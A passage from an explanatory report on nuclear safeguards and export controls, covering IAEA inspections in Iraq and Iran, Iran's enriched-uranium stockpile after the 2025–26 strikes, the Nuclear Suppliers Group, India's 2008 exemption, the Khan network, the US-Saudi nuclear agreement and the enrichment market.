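| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
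| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 12 months |

The figure for low-enriched uranium counts only the uranium-235, so it corresponds to 1,500 kilograms of reactor fuel enriched to 5%. All the figures allow for material lost in manufacturing, and they are higher than the minimum a bomb could contain. The American physicist Thomas Cochran argued for years that they were far too high, because a skilled designer could build a bomb with much less.

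The times are for a country that has already built and tested everything else it needs. Even so, the goals for the most dangerous materials are loose enough that a country with a store of highly enriched uranium metal could finish the parts for a bomb between two monthly inspections. The IAEA relies on the chance of discovery to deter a government from trying.

Inspectors do not have to prove that missing material went into a weapon. Under a comprehensive agreement, diversion includes removing nuclear material from peaceful activities "for purposes unknown". A government that cannot or will not say where its uranium went can therefore be in breach of its agreement. This rule has become important in Iran.

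### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and inspectors visited its Tuwaitha nuclear research centre twice a year. The buildings Iraq had declared took up little more than a quarter of the site, as the inspector Leslie Thorne (1992) recounts in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*. Newspapers had speculated for years about the rest, but the IAEA had no hard information.

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare everything related to nuclear weapons and gave the IAEA much broader inspection powers. The first team arrived in May. It located most of the declared material, some of which the Iraqis had moved during the bombing and buried in farmland. Much of the rest of Tuwaitha was wreckage that somebody had stripped of equipment and strewn with debris from elsewhere. At Tarmiya, a site that Iraq said made transformers, inspectors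 noticed an electricity supply far too large for that work.

Reconnaissance photographs then showed that Iraqis had dug up large discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the team left. The discs were magnets for an enrichment method that the United States had used during the Second World War and later abandoned. When a second team tracked the equipment to a military camp, guards refused to let the team in. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a back exit. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred loaded vehicles.

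On 7 July 1991 Iraq admitted that it had worked on three methods of enrichment and had nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. That is about forty significant quantities, at ten tonnes each. Some of the uranium had come from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, and Iraq had extracted some itself while making phosphate fertiliser. It had also secretly separated six grams of plutonium, less than a thousandth of a significant quantity. In September inspectors seized documents in Baghdad that described work on a bomb, and Iraqi officials held the inspectors in a car park for three days to try to get the documents back.

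The IAEA's accounting had worked in the sense that the declared uranium was still there, but it could only check what Iraq had declared. The agency could in principle have demanded a "special inspection" of other places, but doing so amounts to accusing a government of cheating. SIPRI counts only two attempts, in Romania in 1992 and in North Korea in 1993, and the second prompted North Korea to give notice of withdrawal from the NPT.

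In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, which a country can add to its safeguards agreement. The country must then describe every building on its nuclear sites, its uranium mines, its trade in specialised equipment, and its fuel-cycle research, even where that research involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already on the site. They can also take environmental samples at other locations. Under the protocol, Iraq would have had to account for the other three-quarters of the Tuwaitha site.

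If inspectors find no sign of diversion or undeclared work in a country with an Additional Protocol, the IAEA can conclude that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It first reached this conclusion for a country in 1999. The process can take a long time even when a government wants to help. South Africa dismantled its bombs, opened its former weapons programme to inspectors and granted all their requests to visit other sites, yet it did not receive this conclusion until 2010.

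The Additional Protocol's main weakness is that it is voluntary, so a government planning to cheat has a good reason not to adopt it. By one IAEA count, 136 countries had a protocol in force, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements.

### Iran's undeclared sites and the 2015 agreement

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a plant at Arak to make heavy water, which some reactors use. As in Iraq, the IAEA had relied on outsiders to tell it where to look.

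Iran replied that it had broken no rule at Natanz, because its safeguards agreement required it to describe a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The agreement did include that rule, but the IAEA had already been asking countries to report a plant as soon as they decided to build it. Iran accepted the stricter rule in 2003 but has since stopped applying it twice, most recently in February 2021. Inspectors also found breaches that the 180-day rule did not excuse. Iran had imported uranium from China in 1991 without reporting it, and had secretly experimented with enrichment and plutonium.

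Iran signed an Additional Protocol in December 2003 and applied it without ratifying it. In February 2006 the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors reported Iran to the Security Council, and Iran stopped applying the protocol. Between 2006 and 2010 the council passed six resolutions, which ordered Iran to suspend enrichment and imposed sanctions, but Iran kept expanding its enrichment program. In 2009 American, British and French leaders revealed a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, which Iran had disclosed to the IAEA only days earlier. By 2015 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges.

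In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Russia, China, the UK, France and Germany. It accepted limits that went well beyond the NPT in return for relief from sanctions. For ten years it would enrich with only about 5,000 of its oldest type of centrifuge. For fifteen years it would not enrich above 3.67% or at Fordow, would not reprocess, and would keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium in the gas form that centrifuges use. That amount of gas contains about 203 kilograms of uranium, of which 7.4 kilograms is uranium-235, a tenth of a significant quantity. To get below the limit, Iran sent about 11 tonnes of material to Russia. American officials estimated that Iran would need a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months.

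The 2015 agreement also gave inspectors more access. Iran applied the Additional Protocol again and let the IAEA monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts, so that Iran could not easily equip a hidden plant. If Iran refused inspectors access to a suspicious site, a commission of the parties could order it to comply by five votes out of eight, so Iran, Russia and China together could not block the order. The procedure took at most 24 days. Critics objected that the main limits would expire and that 24 days was long enough to clean up a small workshop. Supporters answered that traces of uranium are very hard to remove.

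### The stockpile after 2018

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement on 8 May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Trump objected, among other things, to the deal's expiry dates and its failure to cover Iran's missiles. For a year Iran stayed within the limits while the other parties tried to preserve some of the trade it had been promised. In July 2019 it exceeded both the 300-kilogram cap and the 3.67% ceiling. It began enriching to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April, days after sabotage at Natanz that it blamed on Israel.

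In February 2021 Iran had also stopped applying the Additional Protocol and closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors. Inspectors could still measure the uranium at the declared plants, and the IAEA's quarterly reports recorded the growing stockpile. The last column below divides the uranium-235 by the 25 kilograms in a significant quantity, treating all the material as 60% enriched.

| Date | Uranium enriched to up to 60% | Significant quantities |
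|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | 33.2 kg | 0.8 |
| February 2023 | 87.5 kg | 2.1 |
| February 2024 | 121.5 kg | 2.9 |
| February 2025 | 274.8 kg | 6.6 |
| May 2025 | 408.6 kg | 9.8 |
| 13 June 2025 | 440.9 kg | 10.6 |

The sharp rise in early 2025 followed a diplomatic dispute. In November 2024 the Board of Governors criticised Iran for failing to cooperate, and Iran responded by announcing that it would expand its programme. The United States, the UK, France and Germany said the expansion had "no credible peaceful rationale", in a statement published by the State Department (2024).

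Under the assumptions in Holdren's calculation, enriching uranium to 20% takes about 90% of the work needed to reach weapons grade, and enriching it to 60% takes about 97%. Iran reached 60% at declared plants, where inspectors recorded the quantities. This did not by itself break the NPT, which sets no limit on enrichment. SIPRI notes that any country complying with its safeguards agreement could in theory hold weapons-grade uranium, and South Africa still has hundreds of kilograms of weapon-usable uranium under inspection. A bomb also requires more than enriched uranium, and in March 2025 American intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was not building one and had not restarted the weapons programme it halted in 2003.

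Iran was in breach for other reasons. For years it had failed to explain evidence of undeclared nuclear material and activities, mostly from before 2003. After long negotiations over two of the sites, inspectors took environmental samples at one of them in 2020, according to the Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The resolution accused Iran of "sanitizing locations", as quoted by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran.

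### What inspectors lost after the strikes

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, 13 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The attacks, which ended on 24 June, destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working, at Natanz and Fordow. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

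The strikes set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but they also caused the IAEA to lose track of the country's existing stock. Just before the attacks, the agency estimated Iran's total enriched stock at 9,874.9 kilograms, nearly fifty times what the 2015 agreement allowed. This included 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60%, of which the agency had verified 432.9. A year later, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) acknowledged that the agency could no longer give the size, composition or whereabouts of any of this stock.

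Inspectors regained some access for a while. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, and by November Iran had admitted inspectors to almost all the undamaged sites in Tehran, according to the Iranian agency IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran*. On 20 November the Board passed another resolution criticizing Iran, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped once more.

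Since then inspectors have returned to the Russian-fueled Bushehr nuclear power plant, in June and again in September 2026. In November the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that these had been the only inspections of the previous quarter (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Bushehr is the least informative site to inspect, since it runs on fuel enriched to 4.5% and Iran's own stock of enriched uranium is elsewhere.

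For the rest, the IAEA depends largely on commercial satellite images. In February 2026 it reported regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to up to 20% and 60%, but the images cannot show what the vehicles carry. The tunnels appear to have survived the 2025 bombing, and the agency and Western governments believe most of the 60% material is intact, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*.

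The IAEA also does not know where a fourth enrichment plant is, what state it is in or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors had planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Diplomats suspect that the plant is inside the Isfahan tunnels.

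Iran blames the attacks for all this. In November it told the IAEA that talks on inspections could not resume while the American president was threatening to bomb its nuclear sites again, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). It also complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and demanded that the agency keep what it learns confidential. Its fear of leaks is understandable, because an inspector's report on where uranium is stored would also be useful to an attacker. The four Western governments say that nothing technical now prevents a visit, and the IAEA maintains that no country can suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

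### Reporting a breach and acting on it

The IAEA cannot force its way into a country's nuclear sites. Its Board can declare a country in breach, cut off technical help and report the case to the Security Council, which can order sanctions or authorise force. After finding Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, the Board waited 15 months before reporting it to the Council. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), France, Germany, the UK and the United States said the delay was meant to give Iran more chances to cooperate.

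On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against, and eight countries abstained. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) says the council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China can veto any action. Both allowed resolutions against Iran to pass in 2006. The inspectors' evidence of a breach was stronger in 2026, so the difference lies in relations among the powers. This fits Coe and Vaynman's argument that the NPT's rules need great powers willing to enforce them together.

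The negotiators of the 2015 agreement had foreseen this problem and gave each party the right to restore the old UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto of that vote would therefore bring the sanctions back. France, Germany and the UK used this right, and the resolutions returned on 28 September 2025. Russia and China reject the move as invalid, which makes the sanctions harder to enforce. Israel and the United States bombed Iran to enforce their own view of what nuclear capabilities it should have. The IAEA's member states have passed resolutions that treat armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities as a violation of international law.

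### Iran's claim under Article IV of the NPT

Iran bases its right to enrich on Article IV of the NPT, which applies to members "without discrimination". Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil enrich uranium as non-nuclear-weapon states. Iran adds that it needs its own fuel because foreign suppliers have been unreliable. It also points out that the United States accepted Iranian enrichment in the 2015 agreement.

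Opponents reply that Article IV protects only peaceful activity that complies with the treaty's ban on acquiring weapons, and that a country which hid its work for years cannot simply ask others to trust its purpose. They also cite the Security Council's orders to suspend enrichment, because Article 103 of the UN Charter puts obligations under the Charter above those in other treaties. Iran regards the resolutions restored in 2025 as illegitimate, so this second argument depends on whether the procedure that restored them was valid.

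On the text of the NPT alone, Iran has a reasonable claim to make reactor fuel under inspection, but its case for enriching uranium to 60% is much weaker. Its one operating power reactor uses Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%, its research reactor in Tehran uses 20%, and no other non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty has ever accumulated uranium enriched to 60%. Iran expanded its program after each diplomatic setback, which suggests that it wanted the stock partly as a bargaining counter, but the stock also shortens the route to a bomb, whatever the reason for making it.

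Iran could end the legal dispute by leaving the NPT. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September 2025 that it would not leave in response to the sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, but members of parliament were debating withdrawal again in November 2026. Iran's safeguards agreement lasts only as long as its membership, so after the notice period under Article X, the IAEA would lose its main legal basis for asking where the 440.9 kilograms had gone.

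## Controls on nuclear exports, and the case of India

India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974. It had never joined the NPT, so the test did not violate the treaty. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States. Canada agreed to supply the reactor before the IAEA existed, and the deal included almost no checks.

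Canada and India had disagreed for years about whether "peaceful" uses of nuclear technology could include explosions. India held that they could, for digging or mining. In October 1970 the US State Department warned India that nobody could tell such an explosion from a weapons test, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), a collection of declassified papers. Pierre Trudeau, the Canadian prime minister, warned India not to use Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device. India went ahead with the test and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The phrase was less absurd then than it sounds now, since Article V of the NPT promised members the benefits of such explosions.

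Canada stopped sending India fuel and equipment. The Soviet Union, which had tried to talk India out of testing, then took Canada's place as a supplier. A supplier that cuts off a customer on its own may achieve little beyond losing the business, which is the basic reason for suppliers to agree on common rules. The United States and Canada did better with countries still hesitating over the NPT. They threatened to withhold nuclear technology from those that stayed out, and Italy, Japan and South Korea had all ratified the treaty by mid-1976.

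### The Zangger Committee and the first suppliers' rules

Article III of the NPT already restricted exports of equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making or using nuclear material, but the treaty does not define the phrase. In 1971 fifteen supplier countries began meeting in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to settle what it covered. In 1974 they published a list of reactors, enrichment equipment and other items, known as the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards. The group, now called the Zangger Committee, has 39 members. It last revised the list in November 2025, according to its paper in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

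The committee had two weaknesses. France, a major exporter, had not joined the NPT and did not want to take part in a body that existed to interpret it. The committee's rules also applied only to the item sold and the material that passed through it. If a country outside the NPT has three reactors and buys a fourth, the Zangger rules require that inspectors be able to check the fourth reactor and its material, but they place no conditions on the other three.

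On 31 July 1974 Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, and his planning staff discussed creating a new forum for suppliers, separate from the treaty. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) began in 1975, when Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the UK, the United States and West Germany met in London. The members quickly agreed on a trigger list and most of the conditions of sale. One condition required buyers to rule out all nuclear explosions, whatever they called them, which closed the loophole India had used.

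The supplier governments could not agree to require full-scope safeguards, meaning IAEA inspection of all a country's nuclear material, as a condition of sale. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history based on British government archives, attributes the failure to France, which regarded any rule modelled on the NPT as discriminatory. By September 1975 the British believed that four of the seven governments wanted the condition and that two more would accept it if France did. The British had suggested an alternative they called "contamination", under which any plant that handled safeguarded material would itself come under safeguards. American officials doubted that it would work, but hoped France would dislike it enough to accept full-scope safeguards on sales of sensitive technology alone. France still refused, and fifteen governments published the guidelines in February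 1978 without the condition. The group did not meet again until 1991.

Stewart shows that the long gap delayed new controls. By 1976 the British government knew that Pakistan was buying industrial goods for its nuclear programme that appeared on no control list. Because Britain had no forum in which to raise the matter, it needed several years to arrange controls on particular items with other suppliers. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 brought the group back together. Iraq had bought uncontrolled industrial equipment and used it to build items on the trigger list.

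### The rules since 1992

The suppliers met in Warsaw in 1992 and agreed on most of the measures they had not agreed on in the 1970s. France, which was about to join the NPT, no longer objected to full-scope safeguards. Since then, NSG members have been expected to sell trigger-list items to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if it accepts inspection of all its nuclear material. In the example above, the country could get its fourth reactor only if it opened the other three to inspection.

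The group also adopted a second list in 1992 for dual-use goods such as machine tools and lasers. A precision machine tool can shape car parts or centrifuge parts, so the guidelines do not require safeguards on every buyer. The exporting government decides each case, considering who wants the tool and why. In 2004 the members added a "catch-all" rule that lets a government block the sale of items on neither list if they may be meant for a weapons programme.

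When a member refuses to sell a dual-use item, it sends the others a denial notice. They should then not approve the same sale without first consulting that member. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls this the "no undercut" policy. It addresses what happened after 1974, when the Soviet Union supplied India after Canada had stopped.

Enrichment and reprocessing have stricter rules, which the group tightened in 2011. The IAEA's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2016) reprints them. A buyer of an enrichment plant must, among other things, belong to the NPT, comply fully with it and have an Additional Protocol in force, with an allowance for countries under a regional inspection system. The supplier should try to build the plant so that it cannot enrich above 20%, and should hand it over without sharing the knowledge needed to copy it.

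The guidelines also cover buyers that leave the NPT, as North Korea did and Iranian politicians have discussed doing. If a buyer's safeguards agreement ends, the buyer must conclude a new one covering everything it bought and anything it made with those purchases. If the IAEA can no longer carry out inspections, the supplier and buyer should arrange their own, and a buyer that refuses should return the goods at the supplier's request. A buyer's promises at the time of sale can therefore outlast its membership of the treaty, though a supplier would struggle to recover a working reactor from a hostile government.

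The NSG now has 48 members and makes its rules by consensus, so one member can block a new rule, as France did in the 1970s. But each government issues its own export licences, and other members cannot block its sales. The group has no secretariat or general budget, and its guidelines are not legally binding. In 2001 Russia sent fuel to India's Tarapur power station under an exception for reactor safety, although nearly all the other members objected. China joined the group in 2004 and later built more reactors in Pakistan, which has no full-scope safeguards, arguing that it had promised them before joining.

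### What the buyer of an American reactor promises

The guidelines take effect through national law, and American law goes further than they do. ADST's *The NPT and the Aftermath of India's Nuclear Test* (2015), a set of interviews with American diplomats, recounts how Congress responded to India's test with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which tightened American law and required the government to renegotiate its existing agreements.

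An American company needs three approvals to sell a power reactor to a country that has no nuclear weapons and has never bought American nuclear equipment.

| Approval | Who decides | What the buyer's government promises |
|---|---|---|
| Section 123 agreement | The president, after review by Congress | Nine conditions covering all nuclear trade between the two countries |
| Part 810 authorisation | The Secretary of Energy, with the State Department's agreement | To use the designs and training only for peaceful purposes, and not to pass them on without American consent |
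| Export licence | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | That this particular reactor, and the organisation receiving it, will come under the Section 123 agreement |

The first approval is a Section 123 agreement, named after a section of the US Atomic Energy Act. The buyer accepts full-scope safeguards, as well as permanent safeguards on whatever it receives. It promises to protect the material from theft and not to use it for weapons or any other military purpose. It needs American consent to resell, enrich or reprocess the material, or to keep highly enriched uranium or plutonium obtained through the agreement. If the buyer explodes a nuclear device or breaks its safeguards agreement, the United States can demand everything back.

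These conditions also apply to what the buyer produces with American goods. For example, the buyer cannot reprocess used fuel from an American reactor without American permission, even if it bought the fuel from Russia or France. Canada had no comparable right over the plutonium from CIRUS.

The president sends the agreement to Congress with an assessment of the proliferation risks. The agreement takes effect after 90 days of session unless Congress blocks it. An agreement that leaves out any of the nine conditions needs approval from both houses.

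Part 810 is a set of Energy Department regulations on nuclear know-how, which no one can take back once it is shared. It covers the engineering drawings, operating instructions and staff training that come with a reactor. American companies can share most ordinary reactor technology with countries on an approved list without seeking approval each time. Transfers to other countries, including India, China and Saudi Arabia, need individual approval, as does any transfer of enrichment or reprocessing technology. Companies often need this approval early, because customers want to see technical details before signing a contract. The Energy Department can grant it even before a Section 123 agreement is in place, as it did several times for Saudi Arabia between 2017 and 2019.

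The company needs the NRC's licence to ship the reactor itself. The State Department first collects the buyer's written assurance and gives the NRC its opinion. The NRC then checks that safeguards, physical protection and the other legal conditions are in place, and that the export would not harm American security.

The president can overrule the NRC. In 1980 the commission voted against sending fuel to the American-built plant at Tarapur because India would not open all its nuclear sites to inspection. President Jimmy Carter approved the shipment anyway, and the Senate let it go ahead by 48 votes to 46.

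### The 2008 exemption for India

India could not meet the condition of full-scope safeguards without giving up its weapons programme, so from 1992 it could buy almost no reactors or fuel from NSG members. The isolation hurt India but did not change its policy. Rakesh Sood, a former Indian diplomat, writes that a group within the nuclear establishment came to treat self-reliance as an article of faith. India designed its own reactors, and in May 1998 it tested nuclear devices and called them weapons, which it had not done after its 1974 test.

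In July 2005 President George W. Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced that their countries would begin civilian nuclear trade. Congress changed American law in 2006 to allow it, and in September 2008 the NSG agreed by consensus to let its members sell to India. Several smaller countries, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, gave way only after strong American pressure.

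In return, India separated its civilian plants from its military ones and put the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards. It also agreed to adopt an Additional Protocol, continue its moratorium on nuclear testing, tighten its export controls and support limits on the spread of enrichment and reprocessing. India chose which plants counted as civilian. Its plan placed 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection and left the rest available for military use.

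Supporters argued that inspectors would see more of India's programme than before, and that India had not passed its technology to others. Critics answered that India had kept its nuclear weapons while receiving the civilian trade that Article IV of the NPT offers to countries without them. They also pointed out that India had little uranium of its own. If it could import fuel for its power stations, it could use more of its domestic uranium for weapons, even if inspectors accounted for all the imported fuel.

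The Bush administration predicted that the deal would lead to reactor sales, but no American company has sold a reactor to India since, according to the Arms Control Association (2026). The deal did help Washington draw closer to India as China grew stronger, which fits Fuhrmann's finding that suppliers use nuclear trade mainly to serve their foreign policy. India applied to join the NSG in 2016. China has opposed its membership because India is outside the NPT, and since the NSG decides by consensus, one objection is enough to keep India out.

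### The Khan network

The worst failure of nuclear export controls began inside a supplier country. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a firm that did research for the enrichment company Urenco. He copied centrifuge designs and learned which European companies made the parts. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 and took charge of its enrichment programme the following year. His agents bought components one at a time, mostly from Western firms. The sales were often legal because the goods were not on any export control list. These were the purchases the British had noticed in 1976.

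From the late 1980s Khan and his associates sold what they had learned. Iran, North Korea and Libya received centrifuge technology, and Libya also got drawings for a bomb. Iran's oldest type of centrifuge is based on a design Khan took from the Netherlands. Middlemen arranged shipments through Dubai. A factory in Malaysia made thousands of parts, and its owners said they had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

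In October 2003, American and British intelligence tracked a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and officials searched it in an Italian port. Libya gave up its weapons programme in December. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day.

The suppliers had written their rules assuming that sensitive technology came from a few industrial countries, which could agree among themselves whom to refuse. But Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates did not belong to the NSG, and Pakistan was a source of the technology. Denial notices do not help when the seller never asks a government for a licence. In 2004 the suppliers adopted their catch-all rule, and the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every country to have effective export controls on items for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Many countries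 have been slow to comply, and enforcing a law against smuggling also requires customs officers who can recognise a centrifuge part.

Khan took drawings, experience and a list of suppliers out of the Netherlands. The original owners still had this knowledge, so inspections of nuclear material could not have detected the theft. But Khan's customers had to buy or make thousands of precise parts, and moving those parts eventually exposed the customers. Someone with stolen biological know-how might be able to use it without leaving similar evidence.

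### Asking buyers to give up enrichment

Some American policymakers concluded that a reactor buyer should promise never to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) made this promise, which supporters call the "gold standard", in its 2009 agreement with the United States. The promise goes further than the NPT, which does not forbid enrichment. The UAE gave up little that it needed, because a country with a few reactors can buy fuel for less than it would spend making it. But it secured the right to reopen the terms if another country in the region got a better deal.

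Saudi Arabia refused to make the same promise for more than a decade. It wants to keep every option the NPT allows, and says it plans to mine uranium and make its own fuel. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow "as soon as possible". The Trump administration dropped the demand, and the two governments signed a Section 123 agreement in July 2026.

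The agreement that the administration sent to Congress on 24 August does not itself authorise enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association, which opposes the deal. Saudi Arabia may enrich uranium covered by the deal if both governments consent in writing after a two-year joint study. The limit would be 5% at first, and a further study could raise it to 20%. When Trump announced the deal, he wrote that it did not allow enrichment, according to NucNet, a nuclear news agency. That is true unless both governments give this consent.

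News reports describe a possible "black box" plant, which Americans would build and run without letting Saudi staff see inside the centrifuges. This would make the technology harder to copy, much as the NSG guidelines recommend, but it leaves open what would happen if a future Saudi government seized the plant. The United States has never before transferred enrichment technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state.

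The other dispute is over inspections, because Saudi Arabia does not have to adopt an Additional Protocol. Instead, the IAEA will apply a special bilateral agreement that allows inspections at 24 hours' notice, but only at sites where Saudi Arabia and the United States work together. Such an agreement would not have given inspectors access to the undeclared sites where Iraq hid its programme. The administration maintains that its extra safeguards more than make up for the lack of a protocol. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned that the exception would undermine efforts to persuade every country to adopt one.

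The deal may also conflict with the NSG's rule that buyers of enrichment technology need an Additional Protocol. Until a buyer has one, the rule accepts other "appropriate safeguards agreements" approved by the IAEA's Board, wording that suited Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other. The administration could argue that its bilateral agreement qualifies, since the Board must approve it. That reading would make a temporary exception permanent, and other suppliers could use it for their own customers.

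Supporters of the US-Saudi deal say Russia or China would otherwise sell to Saudi Arabia with fewer conditions. The Arms Control Association replies that neither has supplied enrichment technology so far, and that Russia prefers to sell reactors with a lifetime supply of fuel. *Approving the US-Saudi nuclear deal while reducing proliferation risks* (Brookings, 2026) takes a middle position. The choice depends partly on how much influence the United States would gain as the supplier. Miller's evidence suggests that long dependence on foreign fuel and parts restrains a country, but a Saudi enrichment plant would reduce that dependence.

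As of early December 2026, the agreement was due to take effect later in the month, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), an analysis from a Washington institute that studies the Gulf. Trump has insisted that it will go ahead only if Saudi Arabia joins the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab countries recognised Israel, but the text contains no such condition. Democrats take control of both houses in January and could attach conditions to export licences, as Congress once did for China. The UAE could respond to the terms by asking to reopen its own agreement, and Iran has less reason to accept an Additional Protocol or a long pause in enrichment if its rival Saudi Arabia avoids both.

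### Do the suppliers form a cartel?

Countries outside the NSG have long complained that a closed club of sellers writes rules for everyone else. The members worried about this from the beginning. They kept their first meetings secret, and published the guidelines partly to answer criticism after leaks to the press. British officials preparing for the 1975 talks wanted rules that would not affect the UK's status as a nuclear-weapon state or burden its nuclear industry. France wanted common rules partly so that no supplier could win orders by asking for weaker safeguards.

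The group replies that it sets no limits on supply and takes no joint decisions on licences. By its own account, its members have refused listed items to few parties to the NPT, and almost all refusals have been to countries with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. Most members also import much of their nuclear equipment and must give the same assurances as any other buyer. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa have all chaired the group in recent years, so it is less of a rich countries' club than its critics suggest.

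The reply is fairly convincing on ordinary reactor sales. A commercial cartel restricts output to raise prices, whereas Russia, France, South Korea and the United States compete hard for reactor contracts. But outsiders cannot check the claim about refusals, because members keep their denial notices confidential.

The objection is stronger for enrichment. The rules make it hard for a newcomer to buy the technology from any of the four companies that dominate the market. The suppliers have a security reason for this restriction, but it also protects their business. At the 2026 NPT review conference, the Argentine ambassador reported that the group had finished a five-year review of enrichment technology and commercial practices and decided that its special arrangements for new enrichment technology needed no changes (Tropepi 2026, *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*).

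The exemption for India is harder to defend as neutral. The suppliers waived full-scope safeguards for India, which had built a bomb, but still require them of every other non-nuclear-weapon state, including those that have never sought one. A government that gives up enrichment also has to trust the same suppliers to keep selling it fuel, even during a political dispute.

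## Guaranteed fuel supply and the uranium bank in Kazakhstan

Several governments and one private charity have tried to make that trust easier by guaranteeing supplies of reactor fuel. Enrichment plants can make both reactor fuel and bomb material, so non-proliferation is easier if few countries own them. A country that can always buy fuel, even during disputes with the sellers, loses its best civilian reason to build its own plant. If it builds one anyway, other governments have more reason to ask why.

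Price alone should discourage most countries from building their own enrichment plants. The World Nuclear Association estimates that a typical large reactor needs about 140,000 SWU of enrichment a year. American reactor operators paid an average of $108.70 per SWU in 2025, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2026). At that price, enrichment costs about $15 million a year per reactor, roughly 5% of the cost of its electricity. A country with one or two reactors would struggle to recover the cost of a plant from a bill that small. It worries more that suppliers will refuse to sell, because a missing $15 million order can shut down a power station that cost billions.

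### The enrichment market

A reactor operator usually buys its fuel in four stages, paying separate firms for the uranium, its conversion to gas, its enrichment and the finished fuel assemblies. The enricher processes uranium that the customer already owns. Supply can fail at any stage, but enrichment has the fewest sellers.

| Company | Where its plants are | Capacity in 2022 (million SWU a year) | Share |
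|---|---|---|---|
| Rosatom | Russia | 27.1 | 44% |
| Urenco | UK, Germany, Netherlands, US | 17.9 | 29% |
| CNNC | China | 8.9 | 14% |
| Orano | France | 7.5 | 12% |
| Others | Mainly Brazil and Japan | 0.1 | Under 1% |

These World Nuclear Association figures are for capacity, which differs from sales. In September 2025, a Rosatom executive put the company's share of the world market at nearly 40%, according to China Daily (2025). CNNC mostly supplies Chinese reactors. The other three companies hold most of the capacity that serves foreign buyers, according to the US Geological Survey. A foreign buyer that rules out Russia therefore has two main sellers to choose from.

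Buyers and sellers protect themselves with long contracts. In 2025 Urenco agreed to enrich uranium for the French and British reactors of the power company EDF for 15 years, according to Power Technology's *Urenco signs uranium deal with EDF* (2025). At the end of that year Urenco had €21.3 billion of orders, some running into the 2040s. Enrichers want such commitments before they pay for new centrifuges. Customers benefit too, since a buyer with ten years of deliveries on order does not have to buy at crisis prices.

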